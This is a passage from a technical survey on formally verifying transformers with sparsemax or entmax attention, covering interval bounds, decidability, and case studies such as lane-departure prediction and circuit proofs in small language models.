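Consider the vector (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1), which has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. If every coordinate can move by up to 0.05, then v₁ − μ lies between 0.025 and 0.175, and σ lies between 0.05 and 0.15. Bounding the two separately gives a range of about 0.17 to 3.5 for their ratio. Much of this range is impossible, because the ratio cannot exceed √3, about 1.73, for a vector of four coordinates.

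Liao and colleagues used a variant without the division:

yᵢ = wᵢ·(vᵢ − μ) + bᵢ

The mean is linear in the coordinates, so the whole operation is linear. They chose it because dividing by a small standard deviation makes the bounds loose. Their network predicts from one second of driving data whether a vehicle is about to leave its lane. Layer normalization made almost no difference to the accuracy of the sparsemax versions:

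| Layers | Standard layer normalization | Linear variant | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.01% | 98.31% | 98.34% |
| 2 | 98.50% | 98.52% | 98.54% |

Networks with one or two layers are a weak test, though, because layer normalization matters most for training deep networks. Somani tried two remedies on a GPT-2-sized model. The first was BandNorm, a piecewise-linear replacement for layer normalization that centers the vector and separately limits the total size of its positive and negative parts. A model trained with BandNorm from the start had a loss of 3.3180 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, compared with 3.1340 for the GPT-2 baseline.

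BandNorm also made some proofs inconclusive. Somani's method must first show that the perturbation never crosses from one linear piece of BandNorm to another. On a retrained model with about 8,000 parameters, this step failed for 64 of the 128 inputs in each of two tasks, even for perturbations of 0.001, although no decision changed. A matching model without normalization passed at every perturbation size tested, up to 0.01.

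The second remedy was to train with standard layer normalization and remove it afterwards, which Baroni and colleagues had already done for ordinary GPT-2 models. During 5,000 further training steps on a sparsemax model, Somani replaced the 25 layer normalizations one by one with versions that use a constant standard deviation. These constants ranged from about 0.031 in early layers to 0.303 near the output. The replacements were complete by step 3,400, and the remaining steps let the model adapt. With a constant standard deviation, each normalization is an affine map (a linear map plus a constant), so Somani could merge it into the next layer.

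The loss on OpenWebText rose from 3.1969 to 3.2056, which raises perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by about 0.9%. On WikiText-103, perplexity improved from 57.2 to 52.5, but Somani notes that this is a single run and that the extra training may explain part of the gain.

Without the final normalization, the last step of the network is linear, which gives an exact test for perturbations applied there. Suppose the correct token's output exceeds a competitor's by m, and let a be the vector of coefficients that turns the final vector into this difference. Changing each coordinate by at most ε lowers the difference by at most ε·(|a₁| + … + |a_D|), and some perturbation achieves this bound. The decision is therefore robust against this competitor exactly when m is larger than the bound. The test involves no products between variables because these perturbations come after all the attention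 layers. Perturbations of the input still go through the products in attention, even with the normalizations removed.

### What an algorithm can decide in principle

Tarski's theorem, which makes polynomial forms of entmax decidable, also covers a whole sparsemax transformer with a fixed number of tokens, including the products in attention. It covers standard layer normalization too, through the equations for tᵢ and σ above, so removing layer normalization improves the bounds but doesn't affect decidability. GPT-2's usual activation function, GELU, is not built from polynomials, so it must be replaced with a ReLU or a similar function for the theorem to apply.

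Softmax adds the exponential function, for which decidability has been proved only on the assumption that Schanuel's conjecture is true. Macintyre and Wilkie proved this conditional result in 1996 and, according to Berarducci and Gallinaro, also showed that decidability is equivalent to a weaker form of the conjecture. A proof of decidability would therefore also be a result in number theory.

Schanuel's conjecture states that if none of n numbers is a linear combination of the others with rational coefficients, then among these numbers and their exponentials, at least n are algebraically independent. Numbers are algebraically independent if no polynomial equation with rational coefficients relates them. Applied to 1 and e, the conjecture implies that e and eᵉ are algebraically independent. Such facts matter because an algorithm has to recognize exact ties, and computing more digits will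 eventually reveal any difference between two expressions but can never prove them equal.

Without that assumption, Tarski's question remains open. In an o-minimal structure, every definable set of real numbers is a finite union of intervals. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) describes the sets defined by polynomials as the only such structure known to be decidable.

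However, Wilkie proved that the sets the exponential function defines also form an o-minimal structure. Therefore, along any straight line through the input region, the counterexamples of a softmax transformer form finitely many intervals, although nobody has an algorithm that is certain to find them all.

Decidability also depends on fixing the number of tokens. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves that when input sequences can be any length, no algorithm can always determine whether a given transformer accepts at least one of them, even for transformers that contain no exponential function. The proof uses hardmax, which divides the weight equally among the tokens with the top score. Sparsemax gives the same weights when the scores are whole numbers, because the top score then exceeds every lower one by at least 1. The result therefore probably applies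 to sparsemax too.

Limiting the sequence length makes the problem decidable, but it is still NP-complete or harder, depending on how the limit is written. These results concern sequences of symbols from a finite alphabet, so an algorithm can try every sequence up to the limit. A robustness region contains infinitely many real-valued inputs, so an algorithm cannot try them all, and the polynomial form of sparsemax matters.

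Sälzer and colleagues also proved that the problem is decidable at any length, even with softmax, if the transformer computes with a fixed number of bits, as deployed models do. Verification is still infeasible in the worst case. For a fixed length, an algorithm could in theory test every input that the computer can represent, but the lane-departure network takes 140 numbers as input, which gives 2⁴⁴⁸⁰ possible combinations at 32 bits each.

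## How zero attention weights simplify the verifier's problem

A token with zero weight contributes nothing to a head's output, so a verifier can drop the products of the token's weight and value, but only if the weight is zero for every input in the region, not just the one at the center. The verifier can often prove this from bounds on the scores before the solver starts.

### Bounding each weight from the scores

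Suppose that each score zᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. The interval rule with which Liao and colleagues bound each weight is then:

largest pᵢ = sparsemaxᵢ(l₁, …, uᵢ, …, lₙ)
smallest pᵢ = sparsemaxᵢ(u₁, …, lᵢ, …, uₙ)

They state this rule as an observation, and it follows from the signs of the sparsemax Jacobian. While the support stays the same, the diagonal entries are never negative and the other entries are never positive. As one score moves across its interval, the support changes only finitely many times, and the weights change continuously. Weight i therefore never falls when its own score rises, and never rises when another score rises. Moving the scores one at a time to the ends given in the rule takes weight i to its extreme value from any starting point.

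The same rule holds for softmax, as Liao and colleagues note, and for the entmax functions between softmax and sparsemax. Their Jacobians have the same signs because the terms sᵢ = pᵢ^(2−α) are never negative.

Both bounds are exact for a single weight because the scores in the rule lie within their intervals. But different weights reach their extremes at different scores, so a row can't reach all its bounds at once.

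### Deciding which tokens need a switch

The interval rule can fix many of the threshold encoding's zero-one variables in advance. If a weight's upper bound is zero, the verifier removes the token from the row. If the weight's lower bound is positive, the token is always in the support, and its weight is zᵢ − τ. Only the remaining tokens need a zero-one variable.

The verifier can make both decisions without computing sparsemax. A token has zero weight exactly when τ is at least zᵢ, which happens when the amounts by which other scores exceed zᵢ add up to at least 1. Over the whole region:

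- Token i always has zero weight if the sum of max(0, lⱼ − uᵢ) over the other tokens j is at least 1.
- Token i is always in the support if the sum of max(0, uⱼ − lᵢ) over the other tokens j is less than 1.

Many tokens with slightly higher scores can together force a token's sparsemax weight to zero. For example, twenty tokens are enough if the lower bound on each one's score is 0.05 above the upper bound on that token's score.

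Suppose each of the example scores (1.2, 0.9, 0.1) can vary by up to r in either direction. For token 3, the sum in the first test is (1.1 − 2r) + (0.8 − 2r) = 1.9 − 4r, so the token is certain to have zero weight when r is at most 0.225.

| r | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Tokens that need a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.60 to 0.70 | 0.30 to 0.40 | 0 | none |
| 0.225 | 0.425 to 0.875 | 0.125 to 0.575 | 0 | none |
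| 0.3 | 0.35 to 0.95 | 0.05 to 0.65 | 0 to 0.10 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 to 1 | 0 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.23 | 2 and 3 |
| 0.6 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.95 | 0 to 0.50 | 1, 2 and 3 |

The rule also tightens the big-M constants. The constant for token i must be at least the largest possible value of τ − zᵢ. Raising zᵢ raises τ by at most the same amount, so τ − zᵢ is largest when zᵢ is at its lower bound and the other scores are at their upper bounds, which is also where weight i is smallest. At r = 0.4, a single range of τ for the whole row gave the constants 0.15, 0.45 and 1.25. When the maximum is calculated separately for each token, token 1 needs no constant, token 2 needs 0.1, and token 3 still needs 1.25.

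### What a stable support removes

At r = 0.05, the support is {1, 2} for every combination of scores, so it is a stable support. The whole row is then one affine map:

p₁ = (1 + z₁ − z₂)/2
p₂ = (1 − z₁ + z₂)/2
p₃ = 0

Softmax would give narrower intervals here. Its first weight lies between 0.457 and 0.507, half as wide as the sparsemax range. But the softmax formula is curved and involves all three scores, while the sparsemax formula is linear and involves only two.

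A linear formula also preserves the dependence of the weights on the input. Take the head from the previous section, with a query x between 0.8 and 1.2 and fixed keys 1.2, 0.9 and 0.1. The scores 1.2x, 0.9x and 0.1x rise and fall together, but their separate intervals do not capture this. From the intervals alone, the first weight could be anywhere between 0.44 and 0.86. The intervals are still tight enough to prove that the support is always {1, 2}. The solver can then substitute the scores into the affine map instead of using the intervals, which gives p₁ = (1 + 0.3x)/2, between 0.62 and 0.68.

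An attention row over n = 10 tokens, with queries, keys and values of length d = 4, has 40 products in its scores and 40 in its output. Removing a token outside the support saves d = 4 products in each, because the threshold doesn't depend on that token's exact score.

| What the bounds prove about the row | Zero-one variables | Products |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 10 | 80 |
| 7 tokens always have zero weight | 3 | 24 |
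| 8 tokens always have zero weight, 2 never do | 0 | 16 |
| 1 token always has all the weight | 0 | 0 |

The 16 products in the third case can be reduced further, to eight. Because the two weights sum to one, the output is v₂ + p₁·(v₁ − v₂), which requires four products instead of eight. The weights depend only on the difference between the two scores, which is the inner product of the query with k₁ − k₂ and also requires four products.

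Zeros can also confine a perturbation to part of the network. With softmax, perturbing one token changes every token that enters the second layer. With sparsemax, if the perturbed token always has zero weight in another token's row, that row's output is constant and the verifier can compute it in advance. Vasylenko and colleagues count the paths gradients can take in training, and the same count applies to perturbations. If each token attends to at most s tokens, the number of paths through L layers grows as s^L instead of n^L. For two layers with s = 4 and n = 10, that is at most 16 paths instead of 100, ignoring residual connections.

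### How many tokens trained models attend to

In Peters and colleagues' German–English translation models, attention gave non-zero weight to an average of 24.25 source tokens with softmax, 5.55 with 1.5-entmax and 3.75 with sparsemax. Sparsemax therefore gave zero weight to about 85% of the source tokens at each step, on average. These models were recurrent networks with a single attention mechanism, whereas a transformer has many heads with different roles.

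Somani found even smaller supports in his transformer with about 8,000 parameters, although it only had to choose the right closing quote or bracket. The heads he examined attended to 1.33 positions on average, compared with 3.5 when he substituted softmax. At least two-thirds of the rows must therefore have attended to a single position, which makes all their products disappear.

Results are more mixed in larger transformers. Correia and colleagues found that attention heads in translation models with α fixed at 1.5 were mostly sparse and attended to similar numbers of tokens in all three kinds of attention. When the model learned α for each head, a distinct group of heads attended to every available token, while the rest of the encoder's heads tended towards extreme sparsity. Correia and colleagues suggest that an entirely sparse transformer may not be the best one, and speculate that decoder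 heads need to keep most tokens because they see only the translation so far.

Gonçalves and colleagues found that average sparsity rose with every increase in input length, from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, in a billion-parameter language model with 1.5-entmax attention. They measured sparsity as the share of 64-by-64 blocks of attention weights that were entirely zero, so the share of individual zero weights was at least as high. Half of the heads used ALiBi, which lowers a token's score in proportion to its distance, and these were sparse throughout. The other half, which used no position information, were fairly dense at 4,000 tokens and became sparser with length, mainly in the middle and later layers.

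Vasylenko and colleagues give a reason for this trend. If the scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the gap between the largest and the smallest grows roughly as 2σ√(2 log n). For σ = 1, that is about 8.2 at 4,096 tokens and 9.7 at 131,072. The lead the top token needs over the others to receive all the weight does not grow with length, so more tokens fall below the threshold.

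### When zeros do not help

These measurements all count zeros at individual inputs, but a verifier needs weights that stay zero throughout a region. Token 3 in the example has zero weight at the center of the region, but it still needs a switch once r exceeds 0.225. Similarly, a support of four tokens at the center is little help to the verifier if thirty others lie just below the threshold, because they may enter the support elsewhere in the region.

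This is harder in deeper layers because the intervals widen. Suppose the example head has values 10, 0 and −10. At r = 0.05 its output lies between 6 and 7. If a score in the next layer is half of this output, it can vary by ±0.25, five times as much as the scores in the first layer. If all three example scores varied by that much, token 3 would need a switch. Intervals that ignore how the scores depend on one another widen even faster. Bounds can deteriorate quickly even in softmax models with only one attention layer. In Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's experiments on images of two digits with 16 tokens each, CROWN's average lower bound on the margin between the classes fell from 1.9 for pixel changes of up to 0.02 to −8.3 for 0.03 and −74.5 for 0.05.

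The verifier can shrink the intervals by splitting the input region. On any part where a row's support is stable, that row needs no more switches.

Correia and colleagues point out that a model can also learn to avoid zeros by rescaling its scores. Vasylenko and colleagues use a learned scale partly to stop attention from becoming too sparse on long inputs. It multiplies the scores by δ + β(log n)^γ, with learned β and γ. With δ = 0 and γ = −0.5, this factor exactly cancels the growth in the spread of normally distributed scores.

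A dense row needs no switches if its scores are close enough together that every token is always in the support, because the row is then affine. Dividing the example scores by ten has this effect, even if the original scores can vary by ±0.4. The row still keeps every token's products. Rows with many tokens near the threshold are worse, because they need both the switches and the products.

### Designing models with stable supports

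Some zeros follow from the design of the model. In a sparsemax language model with ALiBi, a head subtracts m·D from the score of a token D positions back. Suppose the scores before this subtraction always lie within a range of width R. The current token's score then exceeds the score of a token D positions back by at least m·D − R, so the distant token gets zero weight once D is at least (R + 1)/m. With m = 0.25 and R = 3, only the current token and the 15 before it can receive any weight, however long the input is. The verifier needs only a bound on R to prove this.

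Somani's symbolic rules go further and fix the weights completely, because the rules depend only on token identities and positions, which a continuous perturbation inside the network can't change. For the circuit that closes quotes, this reduced the solver's problem from about 66,000 to 31,000 assertions per connection, but the method requires finding a rule that reproduces the head's behavior.

Training could also encourage stable supports directly. A token needs a switch when the sum in the first test above is less than 1 and the sum in the second is at least 1. Both sums are piecewise linear in the score bounds, so a training loss could penalize such tokens. A similar penalty for a ReLU would apply when its input interval contains zero. The penalty would require computing bounds at every training step and would trade off against accuracy. Liao and colleagues trained their sparsemax models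 without such a penalty.

### Bounding softmax tightly instead

The alternative is to keep softmax and improve the bounds. In the verifier of Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, the exact softmax step minimizes c₁p₁ + … + cₙpₙ, where the pᵢ are the attention weights and the coefficients cᵢ come from the values and the later layers.

With yⱼ = exp(zⱼ), the sum is (c₁y₁ + … + cₙyₙ)/(y₁ + … + yₙ). If only yᵢ varies, this has the form (cᵢyᵢ + A)/(yᵢ + D) for constants A and D, and its derivative is (cᵢD − A)/(yᵢ + D)². The numerator does not contain yᵢ, so the sum rises, falls or stays constant over the whole interval. Each score can therefore move in turn to one end of its interval without increasing the sum, so the minimum is reached at a corner of the box of possible scores.

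Only n + 1 of the box's 2ⁿ corners need to be checked. Let ρ be the minimum. The expression (c₁ − ρ)y₁ + … + (cₙ − ρ)yₙ is zero at the minimum and never negative elsewhere in the box. Minimizing it requires giving every token with a coefficient below ρ its highest score and every token with a coefficient above ρ its lowest. The method therefore sorts the coefficients and tries each place where the list could be split.

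For the example scores with r = 0.4 and the values 10, 0 and −10 as coefficients, the four candidates are 3.22, 1.04, 0.76 and 3.22, so the output is at least 0.76. Bounding the weights separately gives a first weight of at least 0.295 and a third of at most 0.299, which guarantees only that the output is at least −0.035.

The corner result does not carry over to sparsemax. The interval rule puts the extremes of a single weight at corners, but a weighted sum can peak in the middle of an interval. Let the scores be (t, 0, −0.5), with t between −0.5 and 1, and the coefficients (0.5, 1, −1):

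| t | Sparsemax weights | Weighted sum, sparsemax | Weighted sum, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.167, 0.667, 0.167 | 0.583 | 0.315 |
| 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.75 | 0.343 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.405 |

When one token's score rises, softmax and sparsemax reduce the other tokens' weights differently. Softmax reduces them in proportion to their current size, so the average coefficient of the weight it removes stays the same. Sparsemax removes the same amount from every other token in the support. Below t = 0, it removes weight equally from tokens with coefficients 1 and −1, whose average is 0, and gives it to a token with coefficient 0.5, so the sum rises. At t = 0, the third token, with coefficient −1, leaves the support. All the removed weight then comes from the token with coefficient 1, so the sum falls.

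With a stable support, the weighted sum is linear in the scores, so its extremes are again at corners. The slope for a score in the support is its coefficient minus the average coefficient over the support, and the sign of the slope determines which end of the score's interval to choose. If some tokens are undecided, the extremes may lie where the support changes, and the solver uses the switches to find them.

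Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that no valid bound based only on the coefficients and the separate score intervals can be tighter than theirs. In the head with query x, the first softmax weight lies between 0.454 and 0.509, but the score intervals alone allow anything from 0.391 to 0.574. A tighter bound has to account for how the scores move together. Once the support is stable, a sparsemax verifier can do this exactly.

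Long rows add another difficulty for softmax, because many tiny weights can add up to a large total. If one token scores 5 higher than each of 1,000 others, softmax gives it only about 13% of the weight. Sparsemax gives it all the weight, and a verifier can prove this even if every score can vary by ±2. Vasylenko and colleagues prove that adding a token with a low enough score leaves every entmax weight unchanged for α above 1, whereas with softmax it always lowers the existing weights. A proof about a sparsemax row therefore remains valid when a token is added, provided the bounds keep that token's score below the threshold.

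The main advantage of tight softmax bounds is that they apply to softmax models without retraining. When the task was to tell two digits apart, with 49 tokens per image and pixel changes of up to 0.03, the new bound certified 92.5% of correctly classified images, compared with 46.5% for CROWN. With all ten digits, 16 tokens and changes of up to 0.02, the share rose only from 3.3% to 12.9%. In a model that also had a feed-forward layer and classified images of clothing with 70.8% accuracy, combining the new bound with CROWN certified 14.0% of all images, compared with 5.6% for CROWN alone.

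Most of the remaining looseness in their tests came from the bounds on the values and on later layers, and computing those bounds also took most of the time. On a similar model for digits, the combined verifier took about 1.13 seconds per image, including an estimated 0.0002 seconds for the exact softmax step. Replacing softmax with sparsemax would leave most of that work in place, because the interval rule also needs bounds on the scores, and the solver needs bounds on the values to bound their products with the weights.

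## What has been verified with sparsemax models

Three studies have proved properties of trained networks that contain sparsemax. Curry and colleagues verified small auction networks, Liao and colleagues verified a one-layer transformer, and Somani verified selected parts of two language models. Only Liao and colleagues let the inputs of sparsemax attention vary over a continuous region. The auction networks use sparsemax at the output, and Somani's robustness proofs are for perturbations applied after the last attention layer. Nobody appears to have published another exact verification of a sparsemax model, or any exact verification of a model that uses a curved member of the entmax family.

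### Auction networks

The networks of Curry and colleagues take bids and return each bidder's payment and chance of winning each item. The verifier computes a bidder's regret, the most the bidder could gain by lying. Given everyone's true values, the solver maximizes one bidder's utility over all bids from 0 to 1 and subtracts the utility of an honest bid.

Curry and colleagues computed the exact regret, the most a bidder could gain by lying about their values, for 1,000 random sets of values in auctions of two items among one or two bidders. The average regret was between 0.004 and 0.019, depending on the network, where a bidder's utility can be at most 2. Gradient ascent, the usual way to estimate regret, found only about 60 to 80% of the true regret on average.

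Products of variables affected the solving time here too. In the original design, each payment is a fraction of the value the bidder wins, so the solver has to multiply network outputs. With one bidder and two items, solving took 7.2 seconds on average for this design and 0.034 seconds for a network that outputs the payment directly. With two bidders, the speedup for the first bidder almost vanished (5.8 against 5.5 seconds). The number of items affected solving time more than the number of bidders, because it sets the dimension of the space of false bids the solver has to search. Two bidders and three items took 161 seconds on average, while three bidders and two items took 5 seconds.

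### A transformer that predicts lane departures

The lane-departure network of Liao and colleagues takes one second of driving data as ten tokens, one per time step. Each token has 14 features: whether there is a lane to the left and to the right, the car's distance from the center of its lane, its velocity and acceleration in both directions, and seven time-to-collision values for surrounding vehicles. The network predicts whether the car will leave its lane to the left, to the right or not at all within the next second, and when. The data come from drone recordings of German highways.

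The one-layer transformer has two attention heads and a feed-forward block with eight hidden units. The perturbation does not change the last token's binary features, so 12 of the 140 input numbers can vary. The problem still has about 400 constraints such as maxima and absolute values, in addition to the roughly 4,000 linear constraints, 700 quadratic constraints and 2,500 binary variables already mentioned.

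The solver searches for the nearest input on which the network predicts the wrong direction, where distance is the sum of the absolute changes to the features. The property does not involve the predicted time of departure.

### Searching outward from the input

Counterexamples often lie close to the original input, so Liao and colleagues search the region in shells. With a maximum distance of 0.05 and a step of 0.01, the solver first searches distances from 0 to 0.01. If it finds no counterexamples, it searches from 0.01 to 0.02, and so on. Because the solver has already ruled out every smaller distance, the closest counterexample in the first shell that contains any is also the closest overall. One time limit covers the whole search.

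The early shells are easier because their bounds are tighter. In the first shell, no feature can move by more than 0.01, instead of 0.05, so the intervals deeper in the network are also narrower and fix more switches in advance. Where both factors of a product depend on the perturbed token, the largest McCormick error is roughly 25 times smaller, because it is proportional to the product of the two widths. In the last shell, a single feature can again move by the full 0.05, so the bounds are no tighter. The method should therefore help most when there is a counterexample nearby and least when the network is robust throughout the region.

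Liao and colleagues tested the search and their interval rule for sparsemax on five random inputs, with a limit of about an hour for each. Nodes are the subproblems the solver examined during branch-and-bound.

| Method | Mean time (s) | Fastest (s) | Slowest (s) | Mean nodes (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No heuristics | 2,367 | 90 | 3,603 | 9.3 |
| Interval bounds, without the sparsemax rule | 1,704 | 330 | 3,605 | 5.4 |
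| Interval bounds, with the sparsemax rule | 950 | 127 | 2,937 | 3.1 |
| Shells of 0.001 | 756 | 7 | 3,610 | 0.8 |
| Shells of 0.005 | 278 | 15 | 1,277 | 0.3 |
| Shells of 0.01 | 794 | 51 | 1,557 | 1.8 |
| Sparsemax rule and shells of 0.001 | 853 | 5 | 3,609 | 1.7 |
| Sparsemax rule and shells of 0.005 | 297 | 8 | 1,413 | 0.5 |
| Sparsemax rule and shells of 0.01 | 223 | 60 | 644 | 0.5 |

The best combination of heuristics was about ten times faster than using none. The real gain may be larger, because some runs without heuristics stopped at the time limit. On one input, a run without heuristics had neither found a counterexample nor ruled out any distance by then.

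It is harder to say how much each heuristic contributes. Shells of 0.005 alone were almost as fast as the best combination. Adding the sparsemax rule made the search much faster with shells of 0.01 but slightly slower with the two smaller sizes. With five inputs, one hard case can decide these comparisons, and in the best configuration a single input took more than half of the total time.

### Comparison with feed-forward networks

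Liao and colleagues tested whether transformers are more robust than ordinary feed-forward networks. For the latter, they replaced the attention layer with a feed-forward layer of 16 hidden units, which kept the number of parameters similar. The resulting network can be verified with an MILP.

In the first test, Liao and colleagues took 60 inputs that both networks classified correctly and searched up to a distance of 0.03. The transformer was more robust on 26 inputs and less robust on 32, and the two tied on 2. Some transformer runs took more than an hour, so for those inputs they used the distance that the solver had already ruled out. The transformer was already ahead each time, so more time would not have changed the count.

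A split of 26 to 32 is weak evidence for either network, since 58 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about half the time. The result does support the paper's cautious claim that transformers are not necessarily more robust, even though this transformer was more accurate than the other network.

The second test gave a clearer difference. Liao and colleagues trained five feed-forward networks and five transformers, and verified each on 20 inputs with a maximum distance of 0.01. The feed-forward networks were robust in all 100 cases and the transformers in 69. In the other 31 cases, the mean distance was 0.0041.

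The choice of inputs is unlikely to explain a gap of 31 cases, but the 100 cases come from only five networks of each type. Each training run affects all 20 cases tested on the resulting network, and the published totals do not show whether the failures came from all five transformers or mostly from one or two. The networks also had only about 1,600 neurons each and were all trained on the same task and dataset. Liao and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds for larger networks and other data.

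Liao and colleagues did not verify a softmax transformer, only compared its accuracy, so their experiment cannot show whether attention or sparsemax made the transformers less robust. Sparsemax is a plausible cause because its weights can change faster than softmax weights when the scores change. The products in attention are another plausible cause. An attack on a softmax transformer would give an upper bound on the distance to its nearest counterexample, and an incomplete verifier would give a lower bound. Together, these bounds could narrow the question without an exact method for softmax, but they report neither.

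### Circuits in an 8,000-parameter model

Somani checks a different kind of claim, that a circuit follows a simple rule. His smaller model has a vocabulary of 32 tokens and learned two tasks, closing a quotation with the kind of mark that opened it and picking the closing bracket that matches the opening one. Each task has 128 possible inputs.

To isolate a circuit, Somani keeps some of the connections between the model's components, which he calls edges, and sets the contributions of the rest to zero. The quote circuit has three edges and the bracket circuit six. For each, he checked four properties:

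- Equivalence: on every input, the circuit chooses the same closing token as a short symbolic program. The choice is between two candidates, not the whole vocabulary.
- Invariance: inputs that differ only in ways that don't matter to the task lead to the same choice.
- Edge necessity: for each edge, there is at least one input on which removing that edge changes the choice.
- Robustness: no change of up to 0.01 in each coordinate of the network's final vector changes the choice.

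The solver proved all four properties for both circuits. There are only 128 inputs, so running the circuit on each one is enough to establish equivalence, and Somani says this check mainly tests whether the circuit was extracted and encoded correctly. Only robustness covers a continuous region, and its perturbation enters after all the attention layers, so none of the proofs has to establish how sparsemax behaves over a continuous range of scores.

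The formulas were large for such a small model. In a five-edge quote circuit with BandNorm, the piecewise-linear normalization, the encoding needed about 113,000 assertions per edge, or more than half a million in total. The figure of 66,000 given earlier is for the same circuit without normalization. Symbolic rules later reduced the figure to 31,000, but the circuit had changed by then, so only the count per edge is comparable.

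Somani calls these rules programs, and a head that uses one a program head. A program might select the position of the opening quotation mark. The head keeps its learned matrices, which read and write the values linearly. Somani accepts a program only if the circuit's choices still agree exactly on the whole set of inputs. The program doesn't have to reproduce the attention weights, but the positions it selected overlapped with those sparsemax had selected. The number of shared positions divided by the number selected by either ranged from 0.69 to 0.88.

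Getting the model to use the programs was harder. After Somani installed them and trained the model further, it solved the task another way, and removing the programs made no difference. When he penalized this, the computation moved to a later head. He then trained the model to depend on the programs individually and jointly, and replaced the new head with a program too. The resulting circuits contain no products of queries and keys, and the solver proved all four properties for them.

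### A circuit in a GPT-2-sized model

For the GPT-2-sized sparsemax model, where direct encodings were intractable, Somani first tried to find small circuits by pruning. He tested each circuit on prompts not used to select it. One bracket circuit was correct on 247 of 256 prompts, and the next on 255 of 256. In a third round, a quote circuit with 17 edges was correct on 511 of 512. A bracket circuit was correct on all 512, but it had 340 edges and used all 144 attention heads. The nearly correct circuits could not be proved correct on every input, because a single error is a counterexample.

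Somani therefore built a circuit instead of looking for one. He fixed a set of 1,280 prompts, half of which need a single quotation mark and half a double one. He replaced two attention heads with programs, froze every other parameter, and trained only the matrices that read and write the programs' values. These matrices have no effect on the output if the programs are removed, so training them can't create a new route around the programs. The circuit turned out to need only one of the two program heads. The final circuit has three edges, running from the token embeddings through the first feed-forward block and the remaining program head to the output.

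The verifier handles each prompt separately. The prompt fixes the program's attention weights, and the verifier uses exact fractions to determine which linear piece of each activation function applies. The circuit then reduces to an exact number for each of the two candidate tokens, or to a linear function of the perturbation in the robustness check, so the solver has nothing left to search. Verifying all 1,280 prompts took 66.61 seconds, including 16 seconds of one-time preparation. An earlier encoding, which kept every intermediate variable, took about 494 seconds to build for a single prompt. At that rate, the full set would have taken more than a week.

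For this circuit and these 1,280 prompts, Somani proved the following:

| Property | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit chooses the same quotation mark as the reference program on all 1,280 prompts |
| Invariance | Irrelevant differences between these prompts never change the choice |
| Edge necessity | Removing any one of the three edges changes the choice on 640 prompts |
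| Robustness | No change of up to 0.01 per coordinate of the final vector changes the choice |

The smallest perturbation that could change any choice was about 0.015 per coordinate, and the median was about 0.023. The proofs do not extend to other prompts, and the solver found a counterexample outside the set. They also do not cover the rest of the vocabulary or how the original attention heads worked. The whole model does not depend on the circuit either. With both program heads removed, it still chose the correct mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, because another part of the frozen network does the same job.

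These proofs don't use sparsemax, because the only attention head in the circuit is a program. Somani suggests that the method may also work for models trained with softmax, since the verifier never encodes the rest of the network. But for fixed prompts, sparsemax may make the program unnecessary. Without layer normalization, a sparsemax head's scores and weights are exact fractions that the verifier could compute without search once the prompt is known, whereas softmax weights are generally irrational. Somani doesn't report testing this, and the fractions might become too long to be practical.

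Another method verifies an explanation without changing the model. It trains a small ReLU network to copy a circuit's decisions, and a solver then compares a symbolic program with the copy. The solver found a three-token input that refuted a proposed program for tracking quotation marks, and it proved that a bracket-counting program was correct on a bounded set of inputs. Both results apply to the copy, and to the original circuit only where the copy matches it.

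### Support in verification tools

Curry et al. and Liao et al. wrote their own encodings for Gurobi. Dedicated verifiers are often much faster on standard networks, but they are of little help with sparsemax.

The field's annual competition is a good guide to what these tools cover. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 benchmarks on which seven tools competed, and none of the descriptions mentions sparsemax or entmax. The vision transformer benchmark uses softmax and replaces layer normalization with batch normalization, which is linear once training ends. Its two models have only two and three layers and classify about 60% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color images. Two other benchmarks include vision transformers among their networks. The organizers scheduled the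 next edition for July 2026 but do not appear to have published a report on it.

The winner in 2025 was α,β-CROWN, which combines fast linear bounds with branch-and-bound. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound* (2024) extended its branching from ReLUs to other nonlinear operations, including the multiplications in vision transformers. According to *Custom Operators*, a user can add an unsupported function to the underlying library, auto_LiRPA, by defining the function, wrapping it in a network module, and writing a class that computes its bounds. For sparsemax, the interval rule is an obvious starting point. Bounds alone would give sound proofs, but complete verification would also require splitting cases by which tokens are in the support.

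Marabou, an SMT-based verifier, comes closer to supporting sparsemax exactly. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) lists 12 types of nonlinear constraint. Sparsemax is not among them, but ReLUs and disjunctions are, and these are enough to write the threshold encoding. The SMT search can split both into cases, but it cannot split softmax or products of two variables, which Marabou handles through bounds and its linear-programming component. A user could therefore express sparsemax in Marabou, but the products in attention would still prevent a complete search.

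Recent research on transformers has mostly improved bounds rather than exact encodings. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei, et al., 2026), by a team that overlaps with Marabou's, tightens the bounds on the inner products in attention.

Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, challenges the idea that softmax is the main obstacle. The paper considers the problem of maximizing a linear function of the output of a single softmax head whose tokens vary independently. If the query is fixed and the other tokens vary, an algorithm can find this maximum exactly in polynomial time. Let sⱼ be the score of token j and hⱼ its contribution to the function. The function exceeds a number r exactly when the sum of exp(sⱼ)·(hⱼ − r) is positive. With a fixed query, each term depends on only one token, so the algorithm can maximize the terms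 separately and then find the r at which the maxima add up to zero.

If the query varies as well, the problem is NP-hard even with two tokens. Ataei attributes this to the product of query and key, which remains when sparsemax replaces softmax. He also gives an incomplete method whose error shrinks with the square of the perturbation size. On GPT-2's 144 heads, its bounds were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those of linear bound propagation, the technique behind α,β-CROWN. These results cover one head at a time, so they do not replace a proof about a whole network. The only work Ataei cites on exact worst cases with sparsemax attention is by Liao and colleagues.

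## What sparsemax and entmax cost in accuracy and training speed

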